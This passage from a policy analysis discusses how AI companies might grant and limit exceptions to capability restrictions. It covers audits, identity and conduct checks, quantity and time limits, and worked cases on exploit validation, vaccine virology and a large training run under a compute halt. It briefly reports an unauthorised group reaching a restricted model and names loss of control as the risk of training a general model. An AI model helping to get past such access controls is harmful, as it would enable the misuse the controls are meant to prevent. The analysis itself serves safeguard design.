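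Audits are the most effective of the three and the most likely to be too expensive. The controls Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, such as company-controlled devices and background checks, are routine for a bank, but a four-person testing firm may not be able to afford them. A company could audit a random sample of members each year, choosing more from the tiers with the fewest safeguards. Most small firms would then face only the possibility of an audit, which may be enough to keep them careful.

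OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a customer to pay any damages that OpenAI owes to third parties because someone used the customer's credentials in breach of the terms. A careful customer may never pay anything. However, the clause does little to deter a hostile state, and a university laboratory could not pay the damages from an epidemic.

The trade model only partly applies to AI. Trading partners tolerate each other's use of escape clauses because each expects to need one later. An AI company and its customers are bargaining over an exception whose worst effects would fall on other people, so they have reason to set the penalty too low. That is an argument for a regulator to set at least the minimum penalty.

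### Who, what, how much and how long

Checks on who someone is are the easiest to reuse, because an FBI clearance or a verified passport remains useful when the holder starts a new project. But they do little against a trained scientist working for a hostile state, and they intrude on everyone else. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that a company may store a scan of a consumer's identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of their face. Still, identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans during the June export order.

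Checks on people's conduct have caught more of the serious misuse. Anthropic found its five biology cases by looking at how people used its models, and the judges in the whaling case compared Japan's catches and papers with its plan. The two kinds of check work best together. OpenAI requires a biology applicant's research purpose to fit its institution's mission, so a dental school that wanted to study haemorrhagic fevers would have to explain why. The company also requires customers to report any material change in what they told it, since an application that was accurate at first can gradually become false.

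Limits on how much someone may have are easy to enforce if the harm depends on quantity. A limit of one tonne of nerve agent is meaningful for a country, but one vial of bacteria can be grown into many. Anthropic limits the number of people in its two higher cyber tiers, including all account administrators. This leaves fewer logins to steal, but one approved tester can still write any number of exploits.

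AI companies use time limits on access less than any other condition. Anthropic's cyber members have had to replace their access keys every seven days, but the published rules set no date on which a member must qualify again. Replacing keys limits the damage if one is stolen, but it doesn't end access for a company that has changed owners or a team that finished the relevant work a year ago. Yearly renewal would address both cases, and it did more than any other condition to shrink the exemption for methyl bromide.

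### Five failures and what would have caught them

The clearest case of wrongly granted access is that of Larry Wayne Harris, who obtained plague bacteria in 1995 using a forged letterhead with his home address on it. The supplier's staff could have caught him by looking up the laboratory themselves and calling it. Anthropic now asks for evidence it can check in a public registry or with the issuer, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This makes forgery harder, but a real company with a dishonest purpose would still pass.

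The most relevant case for diversion is that of the unauthorised group that reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch. A separate login for each person, tied to an employer-managed device, would have made stolen or shared access harder to use and easier to notice. Quick reporting also matters, because the partner may find out before the AI company does. OpenAI requires its biology customers to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours and to name someone responsible for handling insider threats.

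Japan's research whaling is the best example of scope widening. Japan began its larger second Antarctic programme before the final review of the first. If Japan had needed a favourable review before issuing new permits, the poor scientific return would have become an obstacle in 2005, rather than emerging in a court case nine years later.

Lobbying is harder to prove, because a government that asks for an exemption for its farmers may be right about what they need. The American request for methyl bromide in 2005 is the most suspicious case, because the exemption allowed the United States more than the limit in force just before the ban. An exemption from a ban should not exceed what was lawful the year before, and a ceiling at that level would have prevented this. Outside experts should also have reviewed the claim of market disruption, which each applicant judged for itself.

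The exception for Schedule I drug research was too slow. Researchers reported waiting more than a year to register, and many chose to study other drugs. Officials would have seen the problem earlier if they had published waiting times and counted abandoned applications, since people who never apply do not appear in the approval figures. AI companies may repeat this mistake. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says high demand is making reviews take longer, without saying how long. Applicants who qualify get a lower tier of access while they wait, which makes the delay less harmful.

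### An ordered test

Whoever receives a request for an exception could ask these questions in order.

1. **Is the benefit unavailable under the general rule?** If ordinary users can already get it, refuse the request. If the rule blocks harmless work for many people, narrow the rule.
2. **Is the domain separable from the danger?** Free the harmless part without vetting anyone, and apply the remaining questions only to the rest.
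3. **Can the reviewer check eligibility by something hard to fake?** If not, offer the applicant finished results instead of the capability itself.
4. **Can someone see misuse and withdraw access?** If not, treat the decision as permanent.
5. **How bad is one failure?** If society could not recover from it, keep that part closed to everyone, including approved users.
6. **When does the exception end?** Set a date, and make the user show a continuing need.

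Asking the questions in this order saves work, because many requests will end at the first or second, before anyone has to check the applicant's identity. A reviewer who starts with identity, as a company does when it draws up a list of trusted partners, may give access to familiar applicants who do not need it. The severity of a failure comes late because it depends on what the earlier conditions leave possible, but a failure could be severe enough to override all the earlier answers. Severity also determines how strict the identity checks must be, as in the cost-benefit calculation in the first section.

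### A power-grid supplier looking for flaws in its own code

A company that makes software for substation switching equipment may not need an exception, because it could already start with the public models. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has let anyone use Fable to find software flaws, and the public models can also review code and help fix known problems.

It cannot confirm that a flaw is exploitable. That matters to this supplier because a grid operator may have to take equipment out of service to install an update, and will want to know that the danger is real. Confirming that a flaw is exploitable is inherently dangerous, because an exploit that works on the supplier's test bench will also work on the same equipment in every substation that has not installed the fix.

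The supplier can show fairly easily that it is eligible. It can give its registration number and prove that it controls the code, for example by signing a file with the cryptographic key it uses for its software updates. An attacker would have to steal that key first, and anyone who had it could already do great damage. Anthropic could watch the supplier's use of the model and close the account, but it could not take back an exploit. The supplier should therefore restrict the work to a few named engineers and keep the exploits on machines not connected to the internet.

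One failure could cut off electricity to many people, though engineers can usually restore power. The request deserves approval at the lowest tier that covers it. Anthropic includes validating flaws in Defense Access, which it says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. If the supplier wants to write attack tools regularly, it should apply for Red Team Access. Attacking a customer's live grid would require the customer's permission, a separate approval for outside work, and probably the highest tier.

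The approval could last a year. To renew it, the supplier should report how many flaws it confirmed and how many it fixed, because a growing list of unfixed flaws in grid equipment would be a reason to stop looking for more.

### A vaccine team working on a dangerous virus

Suppose a university team wants to design a vaccine against a virus that kills a large share of the people it infects. Fable sends virology questions to a weaker model, so the team should first find out how much that model can help. The team could also apply to OpenAI, whose biology access terms list vaccine development as an approved use of its mainline models. OpenAI offers its most capable biology models separately, and the team should request those only if the mainline models aren't enough.

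Much of the work in a vaccine project, such as planning a trial, analysing blood samples and scaling up production, would give an attacker little help, and a good filter should allow it for anyone. The difficult questions are the dual-use ones, such as how the virus infects cells and how it might escape immunity.

The team may have better credentials than almost any other applicant. If the virus is on the US select agent list, officials have inspected the laboratory and the FBI has checked each person with access. An institutional biosafety committee may also have reviewed the project. NIH proposed in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to strengthen these committees and extend its biosafety guidelines to all biohazards, while removing paperwork for low-risk research. A committee's approval would help an AI company because, unlike a clearance, it can describe a particular project. But the committee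 belongs to the applicant's own institution, so the company should also contact whoever funds the work.

The company can monitor the project, but one month of logs is too short for work that will take years. It could keep a summary of the topics the team asked about until the project ends and delete the full text sooner. It could also compare the team's questions with the protocol the committee approved.

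The team should not have access to every topic, because one failure could start a pandemic. It should get answers to the dual-use questions its protocol requires, while the most dangerous topics stay closed. This will occasionally block a legitimate question, which the team could then take to a government laboratory. Staff there could do the analysis and return only the part needed for the vaccine. That would be slow in an outbreak, so the company and the laboratory should agree on the procedure beforehand.

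Access should end when the approved protocol ends. If the team then wants to work on a different virus, it should apply again, but the company can reuse its checks on the people and the building.

### A large training run for cancer research

Suppose that a halt is in force on the terms of MIRI's draft treaty, and a cancer institute asks to train a model with 5e24 FLOP, five times the limit. The institute should first have to show what the extra computation would achieve. It could do this by training three smaller models, with 1e22, 1e23 and 9e23 FLOP, all of which the draft would allow under monitoring. There is a case for the larger run if predictions of how tumours respond to drugs improve steadily with size, but not if they have stopped improving. The judges in the whaling case applied a similar test to Japan's catch targets.

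The next step depends on what the model will be trained on. Training it only on genomes, proteins and medical scans would mostly avoid the danger that led to the halt. If the institute also wants the model to read papers and write code, it is asking for a general model, which would carry that danger.

The institute's reputation is weak evidence here. Inspectors can examine the training code and data, which are harder to fake than a statement of purpose. They can also stop the run if a checkpoint has abilities it should not have, but after the run ends they keep control only if the model stays in a monitored facility.

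A failure of the sequence model could help someone misuse biology. That risk is serious, so the institute should leave out data on dangerous viruses, which most cancer research hardly needs. A failure of the general model could be the loss of control that the halt is meant to prevent.

So the sequence model should go ahead in a monitored facility, and the general model should not. The approval could end when the run has used 5e24 FLOP, since a time limit alone would let the institute use more compute by adding chips. Access to the finished model would need renewal each year. The institute can use existing general models to read papers and write code, and it can ask again if it finds specific work they cannot do.
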